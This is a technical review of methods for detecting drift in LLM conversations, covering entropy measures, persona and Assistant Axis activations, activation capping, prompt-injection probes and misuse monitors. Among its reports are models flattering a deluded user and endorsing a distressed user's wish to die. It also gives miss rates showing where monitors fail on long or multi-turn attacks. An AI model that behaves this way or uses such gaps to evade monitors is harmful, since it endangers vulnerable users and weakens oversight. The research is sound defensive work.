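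When Hafez and colleagues first described the experiment, they said that they had calculated everything from token frequencies, but not how they had obtained the joint entropies. In their fuller account, they explain that they treated each text as a bag of tokens, a count of how often each token occurs regardless of order. For a joint entropy such as H(S,A), they combined the bags and took the entropy of the mixture, "without modeling explicit alignment or co-occurrence across variables".

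The entropy of a mixture is not a joint entropy, as the following analysis of the published method shows. Suppose the context is "a a", the reply is "b b" and the next prompt is "a b". The context and reply each have an entropy of 0, and the prompt has an entropy of 1 bit. Pooling the context and reply gives two of each letter, or 1 bit, and adding the prompt gives three of each, which is also 1 bit. The shared information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, the denominator is 0 + 0 + 1, and P is 1. That is twice the ceiling of 0.5 that Hafez and colleagues proved. They say that a higher value would indicate an estimation error, typically from too small a window. But repeating every letter a thousand times gives the same answer, so the pooled calculation estimates something other than P.

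In long conversations it measures something simpler still. Let w be the next prompt's share of all the tokens. The entropy of the full mixture is then exactly

w·H(S′) + (1 − w)·H(S,A) + D,

where H(S,A) is the pooled entropy of the context and reply. D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures how much the prompt's vocabulary differs from the vocabulary of everything before it. D is the only term that depends on whether the prompt's words match the earlier ones. It can't be larger than the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability w.

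That limit is very low when a short message follows a long conversation. If 6,000 tokens precede a message of 50, w is 0.8% and D is at most 0.07 bits. The three entropies in the denominator could plausibly total 20 bits. A message that shared no tokens with the conversation would then lower P by less than 0.004, compared with a message of equal entropy that matched the conversation perfectly. The reported spread of P in dialogue was several times larger, at 0.029.

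With w and D both close to zero, the formula reduces to roughly

P ≈ H(S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

P is now the next prompt's share of the total entropy, and it depends very little on what the prompt is about. If the context, reply and prompt all had equally varied vocabularies, P would be 1/3. A long context uses more varied language than a single message, which lowers P. If we guess entropies of 8.5 bits for the context and 6 each for the reply and prompt, P is 0.29, not far from the 0.275 that Hafez and colleagues quote as evidence of the cost of agency.

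Hafez and colleagues found that disruptions raised backward uncertainty and had little effect on forward uncertainty, which they interpreted as a "loss of backward legibility". The pooled calculation also predicts this pattern. In this calculation, forward uncertainty is how much one more message changes the pool's entropy, which is always close to zero in a long conversation. Backward uncertainty is the pool's entropy minus the message's entropy, so it rises whenever a message has a less varied vocabulary than usual.

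### Nine detections out of nine

If the fit between the message and the conversation hardly affects P, something else must have changed when the scripted messages appeared, and it may have been message length. A message of n tokens can't have an entropy above log₂ n, so the limit is 5.6 bits for 50 tokens and 7.1 for 140. Hafez and colleagues made all their scripted messages about 40 words long "to control for token-count effects", but the teachers' ordinary prompts were apparently longer. Conversations of 200 turns that reach 58,000 to 94,000 tokens average 290 to 470 tokens a turn. The student's replies account for at most 150 of those, which leaves at least 140 to 320 for a typical prompt.

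The prompts in the disruption tests may have been shorter than those in the long conversations, so this is an inference rather than a measurement. But with the same guessed entropies as before, cutting the prompt's entropy from 6 bits to 5.3 lowers P from 0.29 to 0.27, a much larger change than any vocabulary mismatch could cause. A sensible control would have been to insert relevant 40-word questions at the same turns.

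Another problem is that every disrupted turn came after every baseline turn, and the context grows throughout the conversation. As the context's vocabulary becomes more varied, H(S) rises and P tends to fall even if nothing is wrong. For example, if the reply and prompt have 6 bits each, raising H(S) from 8 bits to 9 lowers P from 0.30 to 0.29. Hafez and colleagues mention a weak negative correlation in long conversations (r = −0.26) as a preliminary sign that P is sensitive to gradual degradation. If the correlation is between P and the turn number, the growing context could explain it.

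Hafez and colleagues also defined detection unusually, as a significant difference, in a consistent direction, between the average P at the five disrupted turns and the average over turns 1 to 30. They checked for this in each combination of teacher and disruption with a t-test, which tests whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. With three teachers and three kinds of disruption, "100%" means nine detections out of nine. The test needs all five disruptions before it gives a result, and it doesn't show that an alarm would have sounded at any particular turn. Hafez and colleagues say openly that they were testing for a shift between phases and did not require individual turns to cross a threshold.

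An alarm needs a threshold. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the alarm sounds at the first turn when a running statistic exceeds a limit b. The designer sets b to control false alarms while the system is behaving normally. Hafez and colleagues could have estimated a false-alarm rate from their undisturbed conversations of 100 turns or more, by comparing turns 31, 46, 61, 76 and 91 with turns 1 to 30 and counting how often the difference was significant. They describe no such count, so the result gives something like a detection rate but no false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is especially important here because both a rise and a fall in P can count as trouble.

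Another limitation is that the scripted messages replaced the user's prompts, which are one of the three things P measures. The student model had not drifted when its teacher brought up a sandwich. An alarm at that point reflects the user's behaviour, and the user may simply have changed the subject. The failures that Laban and colleagues studied began in the model's replies, when it made early guesses and kept relying on them in later answers. This experiment didn't introduce any failures of that kind.

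The measure may even have failed to detect a problem that was already there. In most of the tests, the student could take in only 4,096 tokens at a time. At 290 to 470 tokens a turn, a conversation would exceed that limit after 9 to 14 turns, and the student would lose the beginning. The researchers' S kept every token since the start, so the measure would have continued to count context the student no longer had.

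In the retirement lunch example, a shopping list for six guests contains nearly the same tokens as a list for twelve, so the error would barely change P. The reply about monthly household budgets might not change P much either, if it was about as long and varied as the other replies. If the woman then answered "No, I meant the lunch", P would fall because the message is short. It would fall further if the model had answered correctly and she had written "Thanks, that's perfect". The five different tokens in that message have an entropy of 2.3 bits, which would put P at about 0.14 with the figures used above, the lowest value in the conversation.

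A token count can still detect some faults. If a model gets stuck repeating one phrase, the entropy of its reply collapses and P rises sharply. But measuring that entropy would be enough to detect the repetition, without the rest of the formula.

### Silent uncoupling

P tracked embedding similarity more often (85%) than it tracked the judge's ratings (44%). Hafez and colleagues argue from this difference that the structure of a conversation can deteriorate while the quality of the replies stays high, which they call silent uncoupling. The abstract of *Bi-Predictability*, a preprint on the experiment, describes a regime in which "responses remain strong while interaction integrity degrades".

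The idea is plausible, and the lunch conversation is an example of it in the ordinary sense, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. They count how many correlations were statistically significant, which depends on conversation length as well as the strength of the relationship. Over 100 turns, a correlation of about 0.2 is enough to be significant. A non-significant correlation doesn't show that two measures are independent either, especially when one of them comes from a judge. If GPT-4o-mini gave most replies a 6, there would be little variation for P to track. If its ratings were as noisy as the coherence scores in *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, the noise alone would hide some real relationships.

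The disruption tests also count against the idea that P detects silent breakdowns, which the judge misses. When the researchers deliberately disturbed conversations, the judge's ratings changed significantly in all nine combinations, as did P. P fell without the judge seeing anything wrong only in the undisturbed conversations, where nobody established that anything had gone wrong. Those falls could equally have been false alarms caused by a shorter prompt or a longer context.

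Demonstrating silent uncoupling would require conversations with a known outcome. The split instructions that Laban and colleagues used would work, because a program can check the final answer. The claim would be supported if P fell several turns before a wrong answer in conversations where the judge still rated every reply highly, but stayed level in conversations that ended with a correct answer.

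Measuring whether one message follows from another requires probabilities that take the earlier message into account, which a language model can supply. Gorle, Yadav and Weissman, in *Quantifying Information Gain and Redundancy in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, define the new information in each reply, in bits, and the fraction of the reply that is redundant given the conversation so far. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measure how far a model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model that keeps to the user's goal. Both approaches are less simple than counting, and a reference model that reliably keeps to the goal may be hard to find for an open-ended conversation. Hafez and colleagues have since replaced P in their dialogue paper with measures of the link between one message and the next.

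## Can the link between one message and the next be measured reliably?

By September 2026, Hafez and colleagues had rewritten their March paper about the student and its three teachers and retitled it *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*. They dropped bi-predictability and the 100% detection result and proposed two other measures. One checks for closure at handovers. The other, conditional contribution, is the share of the remaining uncertainty about the next message that the message just sent resolves. They also claim much less than before, writing that the paper "does not provide a validated prospective detector". They leave it to later work to test whether either measure changes when memory, compaction or a handover fails.

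### Closure and its limit

Let R be the text one stage returns, S the text the next stage receives, and T the change the designers intend the software to make in between, such as compaction. Closure requires S = T(R), so if the designers intend no change, R and S should be identical.

A program with copies of both texts could check this in several ways. It could count the messages that differ. It could use Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how often each token occurs on the two sides, but this would miss a change from "eggs but no ham" to "ham but no eggs". Or it could compare only the entropies, Ω = H(Z) − H(S), where Z = T(R) is what should have arrived. Entropy depends on how often tokens occur, not on which tokens they are, so this check would also miss a fault that replaced every "twelve" with "six", if "six" appeared nowhere else. Hafez and colleagues use the entropy difference as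 their main summary, although it is the least sensitive of these checks.

Its attraction is that mathematics sets a limit on Ω when closure holds. The program averages the token frequencies of the last W messages returned and does the same for the messages received, which run one step behind. The two windows share all but one of their messages, so the two sets of frequencies can differ by at most δ = 1/W. Their entropies can then differ by at most

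|Ω| ≤ h₂(δ) + δ log₂(m − 1),

where m is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and h₂(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. Hafez and colleagues used the vocabulary of the Llama 2 model, which has 32,000 tokens. For two messages, δ is 0.5 and the limit is 1 + 0.5 × 14.97, or about 8.5 bits. For 50 messages, δ is 0.02 and the limit is 0.14 + 0.02 × 14.97, or 0.44 bits.

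The limit for two messages is too loose to be useful when messages are short. Two messages of 50 tokens contain at most 100 different tokens, so their combined entropy can't exceed 6.6 bits, and no fault could push Ω past 8.5. The limit for 50 messages is tighter, but the largest value in the human-model conversations was about 0.16 bits, only 37% of that limit. A fault could produce a fluctuation twice as large as the largest normal one without exceeding the limit.

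The data don't test fault detection either. No value of Ω crossed the limit for any window of two or more messages, and none could have, because each log held only one copy of every message. The program used that copy as both the message sent and the message received, so closure held automatically. The limit would have held even if someone had replaced every message with random text. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge this and call the calculation an "identity and indexing check".

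A real test would need a log of what the first component sent and a log of what the second received. A developer with both could compare the texts and catch every unintended change, including those that the entropy difference misses. That works when T is a fixed rule, such as deleting phone numbers. When a language model writes a summary, many summaries would be acceptable, so there is no single correct text to compare against. Hafez and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of the summaries the system produces with those its designers wanted, but few designers could specify the intended probabilities.

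### What a message adds

Conditional contribution uses three messages in a row. To measure the effect of a model's reply, S is the user's previous prompt, A is the reply and S′ is the user's next prompt. To measure the effect of a user's prompt, everything moves along by one message, so that S is the model's previous reply and S′ is its next one. Each conversation therefore has two values of

ε = I(A;S′|S) / H(S′|S).

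The numerator is the amount by which learning A reduces H(S′|S). If a fraction f of H(S′|S) remains, ε is 1 − f.

Suppose a user planning a lunch has just asked about cooking. The next prompt will be about cooking 70% of the time and money 30% of the time, so H(S′|S) is 0.88 bits. Half of the model's replies are recipes. After a recipe, 90% of prompts are about cooking, and after any other reply, the two topics are equally likely. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits after a recipe and 1 bit otherwise, an average of 0.73 bits. If the same figures hold whatever the user asked before, ε is 1 − 0.73/0.88 = 0.17, so knowing the reply removes about a sixth of the uncertainty.

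Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is old. Its numerator has the same form as transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000 to measure how much one process helps to predict another. The formula counts only what the reply adds to the previous prompt in predicting the next one, because replies and prompts can resemble each other without either affecting the other. For example, if a user asks ten questions about cooking and then ten about money, the replies will match the prompts that follow them because both stay on the subject.

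A very dependable assistant could have a low ε. If the previous prompt completely determines the reply, the reply adds no information and ε is zero, however useful the reply was. For example, a model that answered every request for a recipe with a recipe would score zero if the program recorded only "recipe" for each reply.

### Turning messages into symbols

People and models seldom send exactly the same message twice, so a program can't estimate these probabilities from the messages themselves. Hafez and colleagues first converted each message into an embedding, using a small model that reads at most 256 tokens of it. They then grouped the prompts and replies separately with k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting points into a chosen number of groups. Conversations of 25 to 149 turns got two groups of prompts and two of replies, those of 150 to 399 turns got three of each, and longer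 ones got four of each. Each message's group number became its symbol.

Each turn now gives a triple of symbols, (S, A, S′), and the program counts how often each triple occurs. This fixes the main problem with the earlier token counts, which did not record which reply went with which prompt.

Small samples are still a problem. Two symbols allow eight triples, and a conversation of 25 turns supplies only 24 examples. Entropy estimates from so few examples tend to be too low, especially for combinations of variables, which can make unrelated messages look linked. The researchers therefore applied the Miller-Madow correction, which adds (c − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits to each entropy estimate, where c is the number of combinations that occurred and N is the number of examples. With 8 combinations and 24 examples, it adds 0.21 bits.

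Hafez and colleagues also compared each result with shuffled versions of the same conversation. The program groups the turns by the symbol of S and shuffles the values of A within each group. This preserves how S relates to A and to S′, but breaks any further link between A and S′. A reading counts as clear if its ε is higher than the ε of 95% of 2,000 shuffled versions. They treat anything lower as inconclusive, not as evidence of a weak link.

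The test rarely finds a link where none exists. In simulated conversations with no real link and at least 40 transitions (one transition is one triple), it gave a clear reading 4.5% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%. The rate was lower in shorter conversations.

However, the symbols are so coarse that a correct shopping list for twelve guests and the faulty one for six would almost certainly fall into the same group. The retirement lunch conversation would be too short to measure anyway, because it lasted only six turns.

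### Three collections of conversations

Hafez and colleagues took measurements from three collections. The dialogues between people came from PhotoBook, a game in which two players describe photographs to find out which ones they have in common.

| Who was talking | Conversations | Turns in each | Clear for the user or first speaker | Clear for the model or second speaker | Clear for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
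| A person and a model | 58 | 25–1,402 | 36 | 25 | 24 |
| Two models | 8, analysed together | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two people | 2,171 | 25–65 | 784 | 620 | 143 |

About a third of the readings from the game were clear, far more than the 5% or less that chance would produce, so the measure does detect a real pattern in how the players' messages follow each other. But both players had clear readings in only 7% of games, so the two can seldom be compared in a conversation of that length.

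One author of the paper had all 58 conversations between a person and a model, during ordinary work with assistants on three platforms. These conversations are closer to real use than scripted tests, but they can't show how the measure behaves with other users. In 20 of the 24 conversations with clear readings on both sides, the model's replies contributed less to the user's next prompt than the user's prompts contributed to the model's next reply. The median difference was 0.055. The asymmetry is plausible, since a user can ask about anything next while a model generally answers the question. But 22 of the 24 conversations came from a single platform, and Hafez and colleagues label the comparison exploratory. They haven't released the text, so nobody else can check whether higher readings correspond to better conversations.

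### Swapping the replies

If ε measures a link between particular messages, it should fall when those messages no longer belong together. Hafez and colleagues tested this by replacing every A with one from another turn of the same conversation, leaving S and S′ unchanged. The median fall in ε was 86.8% when the substitute was about the same length as the original, 90.0% when it was also dissimilar in meaning, and 92.0% when it came from the same part of the conversation and followed a message with the same symbol.

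These falls are weaker evidence than they seem, because a reading counts as clear only if it exceeds nearly all the values from shuffled copies. Re-pairing the messages more or less at random was therefore bound to lower ε in any conversation with a clear reading. The swaps are more useful for ruling out particular explanations. For example, if ε had depended only on reply length, a substitute of the same length would have preserved it.

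The swaps are less good at ruling out a shared topic. A substitute counted as coming from the same part of the conversation if it lay within 15% of the conversation's length. In the longest conversation, with 1,402 turns, a substitute could come from about 210 turns away, where the user may have been discussing another subject. A reply and the next prompt could then seem linked just because they come from the same part of the conversation. The symbol of S only partly corrects for this, since four groups can't distinguish many topics. Hafez and colleagues accept that the swaps don't isolate the effect of one message on the very next one. Substitutes from two or three turns away would be a stricter test in the long conversations.

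Hafez and colleagues also ran the swaps on much less material than the three collections contain. They used the three longest human-model conversations, all with the same human, and the pooled conversations between models, but none of the 2,171 games.

### How long the conversation has to be

Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a link that really exists. Hafez and colleagues estimated it with simulated conversations in which they had built in a link of fixed strength:

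| Transitions | Power |
|---|---|
| 23–39 | 0.14–0.24 |
| 40 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.44 |
| 250 | 0.84 |
| 800 | 1.00 |

Even after 100 transitions, the test misses a link of this strength more often than it detects one. At one turn a minute, a conversation would take more than four hours to reach 250 transitions. A stronger link would be detected sooner, but the simulated one wasn't especially weak. In the short simulated conversations, it produced an average ε of 0.10 to 0.26, compared with 0.07 with no link.

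Detecting drift is harder than detecting a link because it requires comparing a reading from before the change with one from after it, and both contain errors. The most important change to detect is a fall in ε, but the test cannot identify one. Once ε drops below the threshold, the result is inconclusive, as it would be if the link were intact and the sample too small.

A sliding window covering the latest part of the conversation would give more frequent readings. Hafez and colleagues originally required 60 turns, partly to leave room for a window of 40. On 14 September 2026 they lowered the requirement to 25 because they now take one reading from each whole conversation. A 40-transition window would have missed about three in four links of the simulated strength. A longer window would miss fewer links but react more slowly. Fifty turns after a sudden breakdown, four-fifths of a 250-turn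 window would still consist of turns from before the breakdown.

Combining conversations is more promising. The eight conversations between models had only 23 usable transitions each, but the combined 184 gave clear readings on both sides. A company could perhaps pool its users' conversations in the same way to learn whether a software update had weakened the link overall, but it still wouldn't know which conversation to correct.

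### Measures that give a value at every turn

A monitor for single conversations needs a measure that doesn't require symbols to recur. Gorle and colleagues proposed two such measures at a 2025 workshop. Information gain per turn scores how much of each reply is new, and token waste ratio scores how much is redundant. The team tested both on four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Information gain fell when the conversation supplied nothing new, and waste rose when the models chose words without randomness.

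These measures are suited to detecting repetition, not replies that don't fit. Gorle and colleagues found that asking unrelated questions in one conversation did not reduce information gain compared with asking each question without any history. A conversation could therefore jump between subjects and keep a high score. The reply about monthly household budgets in the lunch example would probably score well too, because everything in it was new. Conditional contribution might eventually show that such replies had stopped affecting what the user said next, but only after far more turns.

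He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, propose weighting each sentence of a reply by its relevance to the question, so that irrelevant novelty does not score well. They embed each sentence and use its cosine similarity to the user's latest question as the weight. The method starts with equal uncertainty in every direction of the embedding space, and each sentence reduces the uncertainty in its own direction. The gain from a turn is half the logarithm of the ratio by which the total volume of uncertainty shrinks. Suppose the precision (the inverse of the variance) in some direction starts at 1 and each relevant sentence in that direction adds 1. The first sentence gains ½ log₂(2/1) = 0.50 bits, an exact repetition gains ½ log₂(3/2) = 0.29, and a third copy gains 0.21. An equally relevant sentence in an entirely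 new direction would gain the full 0.50.

The score needs no LLM judge and runs on an ordinary processor. People preferred the higher-scoring of two dialogues in 84% of comparisons on the MT-Bench benchmark and 66% on Chatbot Arena. They were comparing whole dialogues, so these results don't show whether the score can detect the turn where a dialogue goes wrong. He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing don't intend the score to measure factual correctness. A shopping list for six guests would add about as much to it as a list for twelve, whichever number was right. By design, the score can never go down. The gain from each turn also shrinks as a conversation covers its subject, so a low gain late in a conversation may only mean that the user already has most of the answer.

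Progress is easier to define when a system has a fixed list of things to find out. *Dialogue Telemetry* (Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo, 2026) proposes two signals for such systems, which a program computes after each question and answer. One estimates how much information each category on the list could still supply. The other, a stalling index, detects repeated questions about the same category that bring similar answers and little new information. If the lunch model had begun by asking about guests, budget, diet and kitchen equipment, the stalling index could have shown that it kept asking about the oven. The index would not have helped later, when the model had all the facts and began to neglect them.

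Semantic transfer entropy, from *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026), is the closest per-turn counterpart to conditional contribution. A language model calculates the probability of a message twice, once with the other speaker's recent messages visible and once with attention to them blocked. The average difference between the two log-probabilities is a conditional mutual information, like the numerator of ε. Because the model already has probabilities for every token, the method doesn't need hundreds of turns to estimate them, and it uses the words themselves instead of a symbol for each message.

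A measure that gives a value at every turn may still be unreliable. Goodall and colleagues generated 3,000 conversations of 20 turns, instructing each speaker to think either flexibly or rigidly. Flexible speakers had more influence on their partners' next messages, with an average of 0.52 against 0.46. The difference is statistically significant over so many conversations, but the values varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.36. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen flexible speaker would score higher than a randomly chosen rigid one only about 55% of the time. The main findings held with three different language models, though the values aren't comparable between models. Goodall and colleagues also warn that running a language model for every comparison may take too much computation for real-time use.

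Their study of therapy supports the earlier point that a strong link can be a bad sign. They analysed 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style in which the therapist should draw out the client's own reasons for change. The therapist's influence on the client's next words averaged 1.62 in the low-quality sessions and 0.76 in the high-quality ones. Only 23 sessions were low-quality, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction fits the idea that poor therapists steer the client too much. A monitor that treated a weak link as lost coherence would have tended to flag the better therapists.

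## Do a model's internal activations show that it is drifting?

Goodall and colleagues used a language model's probabilities to measure influence, but they measured only the transcript. A monitor with access to the model that writes the replies can also read that model's activations. Researchers can already use activations to detect some changes of persona, attempts at misuse, and instructions hidden in outside documents. There is much less evidence on coherence. None of the main experiments tested whether activations can be used to detect that a model has lost track of an established fact, such as the number of guests at a lunch.

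### Turning a trait into a number

At each layer, a token's activation is a list of several thousand numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with that many dimensions. Character traits often seem to correspond to directions in that space, so the point lies further along one direction when the model flatters the user than when it is blunt.

Researchers find such a direction by having the model produce two contrasting kinds of text, averaging the activations for each kind, and subtracting one average from the other. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced an automated version in 2025 and called the resulting directions persona vectors. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Chen's team used the vectors to detect changes in a model's character caused by further training, and to steer a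 model by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting it.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, adapted the idea to give a reading at every turn. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement). For sycophancy, five pairs of instructions told the model to be either sycophantic or honest while it answered 40 questions. An LLM judge discarded replies that didn't show the intended trait, and the difference between the two averages became the vector v. The score for a turn is

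s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²,

where a is the activation at the last token of the user's message, a · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖v‖² is v · v.

A two-dimensional example shows the calculation. If the honest replies average (1, 2) and the sycophantic ones (4, 6), v is (3, 4) and ‖v‖² is 25. An activation of (6, 3) has a score of 30/25, or 1.2. If the activation after the next message is (7, 6), the score rises to 45/25, or 1.8. The activation has therefore moved towards sycophancy by 0.6 of the distance between the two averages. The model computes a before it starts to reply, so the score is available before the user sees any of the reply.

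Karny and colleagues tested the scores by instructing the model to show each trait at a level from 1 to 10. For all six traits, the requested level accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the score (R² ≥ 0.90). However, drift happens without such explicit instructions. In simulated conversations with an ordinary assistant, messages written to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Messages written to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06, either because they produced little sycophancy or because the score failed to register it.

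The team also showed the scores to people as they chatted. In a study with 246 participants, those who saw a display rated the chatbot's traits more accurately than those who didn't. The study measured accuracy as closeness to the model's scores, which the display was based on, so the result shows that people can read such a display but is little evidence that the display is right.

### The Assistant Axis

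A separate score for each trait can miss changes that nobody thought to measure. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a single direction that tracks how far a model has moved from its usual persona. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles and answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. They averaged the activations over each role's replies and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default assistant near the consultants' end.

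The Assistant Axis is a similar direction that is simpler to calculate. It is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles that the model fully adopted. A high reading means the model is close to its default persona.

Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. Readings stayed in the assistant's range during coding and writing help, but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held in all three models, whichever of three other models played the user. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept readings high. Readings fell when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, or asked it to write in a particular voice.

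The requests about the retirement lunch were almost all practical, so the reading would probably have stayed high while the model suggested a ham terrine and bought food for six. The axis measures persona, and a model can forget half the guests without any change in persona.

Even for persona, the reading depends heavily on what the user has just written. Lu and colleagues found that embeddings of the user's messages predicted the reading for the next reply with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change from the previous reply with an R² of only 0.10. A steady fall over 15 turns may therefore reflect increasingly emotional messages from the user rather than pressure building up inside the model. A program without access to the model could also reproduce much of the signal from the user's messages alone. Lu and colleagues' finding is compatible with the results of Dongre and colleagues,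 whose measure of drift, based on output probabilities, fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing.

The effect can also be reversed. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker who sells inside information, and the reading dropped. A series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back to the normal range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

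Coding sessions may be more prone to drift than these readings suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in long coding sessions, measured from the replies of 23 models. It pauses the work to ask the model a fixed question about itself, and a judge rates how much the answer sounds like an assistant's. The sessions were longer than Lu and colleagues' conversations, but the questions may do more to explain the different results. If the latest message largely determines the activation reading, a coding request could keep that reading high while a question about the model's identity reveals a change.

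### How well the reading predicts harm

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the default leads to harmful replies. They created 2,750 opening turns by giving the model different roles and harmless questions. They took the reading for each first reply, then asked 440 harmful questions, each in a separate continuation of the conversation. The correlation between the reading and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so the reading accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation in that rate (the square of the correlation).

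Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but those far from it often behaved well, so most errors were false alarms. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, though the demon was more harmful. A reading near the assistant end is therefore fairly reassuring about a model's persona, but a distant one is only a weak reason to interrupt. These models had been told to play a role, so the correlation might differ for models that drifted without instructions.

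### Limiting the activation

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to correct the model directly, with a method they call activation capping. At each token, a program applies the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. If τ is 5, a reading of 8 makes the minimum 0 and leaves h unchanged. A reading of 3 makes the minimum −2, so the program adds two units of v to raise the reading to 5. The program had to do this at several layers at once to have a useful effect, eight of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama.

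The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training, here by assigning it a harmful character. Without capping, 65 to 89% of them produced harmful replies, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, so roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks still worked. It did not lower performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using these same measures, so the results may somewhat overstate how well capping works. None of the four ability tests covers fiction or role-play, where a user may have good reasons for wanting a different persona.

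The chosen limit is close to the default assistant's average reading. That suits a gentle correction applied throughout the conversation, but it would make a poor alarm threshold because many ordinary replies presumably fall below the average.

Capping also provides some evidence about whether low readings contribute to harmful replies or whether both simply follow from what the user writes. Lu and colleagues replayed several conversations with the user's messages unchanged and the activations capped. In one original conversation, Qwen told a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognised the signs of serious distress. The replays show that changing the activations can change the reply,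 but they were a few chosen cases with simulated users, so they don't prove that a fall in the reading causes most of the harmful replies in ordinary use.

The choice of tokens a monitor reads also matters. Karny and colleagues used the end of the user's message, whereas Lu and colleagues averaged over the model's reply. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) tracked readings along the Assistant Axis in one of Lu and colleagues' conversations with Qwen and found that capping made almost no difference to the readings over the user's words. Those readings therefore seem to describe the user more than the model's persona. The experiment was small and didn't isolate the last token of each message, but it suggests that readings taken at the end of the user's message may partly describe the user too.

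### From hidden instructions to whole conversations

Work on activations and drift began with a security problem. A model that summarises a web page may obey an instruction hidden in the page. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, called this departure from the user's request "task drift". They recorded the model's activation at the last token, first with only the user's task in the context and then with the outside document added. They subtracted the first activation from the second and gave the difference to a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up its inputs using learned weights.

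The probes had an AUC above 0.99 on all six models tested. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen document with a hidden instruction a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The test included jailbreaks and malicious requests absent from the training data. On a harder private collection, with long documents, several languages and subtler wording, the AUC for one model fell to 0.934. Training on similar material raised it to 0.989.

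Dongre and colleagues describe this method as tracking activations over turns, but the experiments compared the context before and after a single document. The measured difference was about the same whether or not the model obeyed the hidden instruction. The probe therefore detects that a competing instruction has arrived, not that the model has departed from its task. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that follow-up questions need no new check unless they bring in new documents. No outside document entered the lunch conversation, so a monitor used this way would never have run.

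*NeuroFilter* (2026) extends the approach across turns to catch users who extract private information through a series of harmless-looking questions. It measures how the activation changes as each new message is added to the history, a quantity it calls activation velocity. Velocity might also help detect persona drift, but slow drift has a low velocity at every turn, so a monitor would need to add up the changes.

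The most detailed test of probes on long inputs concerns misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included conversations of several turns but no very long contexts. These are some of their error rates, in per cent:

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
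|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Probe that uses the highest values | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 82.1 | 9.8 |
| Probe that uses the highest short-window average | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 19.7 |

The simple probe failed on long inputs because it averages over every token. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 50 tokens makes up only 1/18,000 of the average. Using only the highest values solves that problem, but in a long harmless prompt, at least one token is likely to score highly by chance. The third probe avoids both errors by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. The false-alarm rates for conversations are rough. They are all multiples of 1/61, so the test set may have held only 61 conversations.

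A conversation that drifts slowly may contain no ten-token stretch that looks wrong, so the probe design that best detects hidden attacks could be bad at detecting drift. This study did not test that possibility, but it does show that probes are practical. They cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as an LLM judge, because the model has already computed the activations they use, and versions of them now run in Gemini.

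Google can do this because it runs Gemini itself. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that methods that need activations don't work with hosted and third-party models, which most businesses use. Karny and colleagues had to run an open model for the same reason.

### New topics, languages and versions

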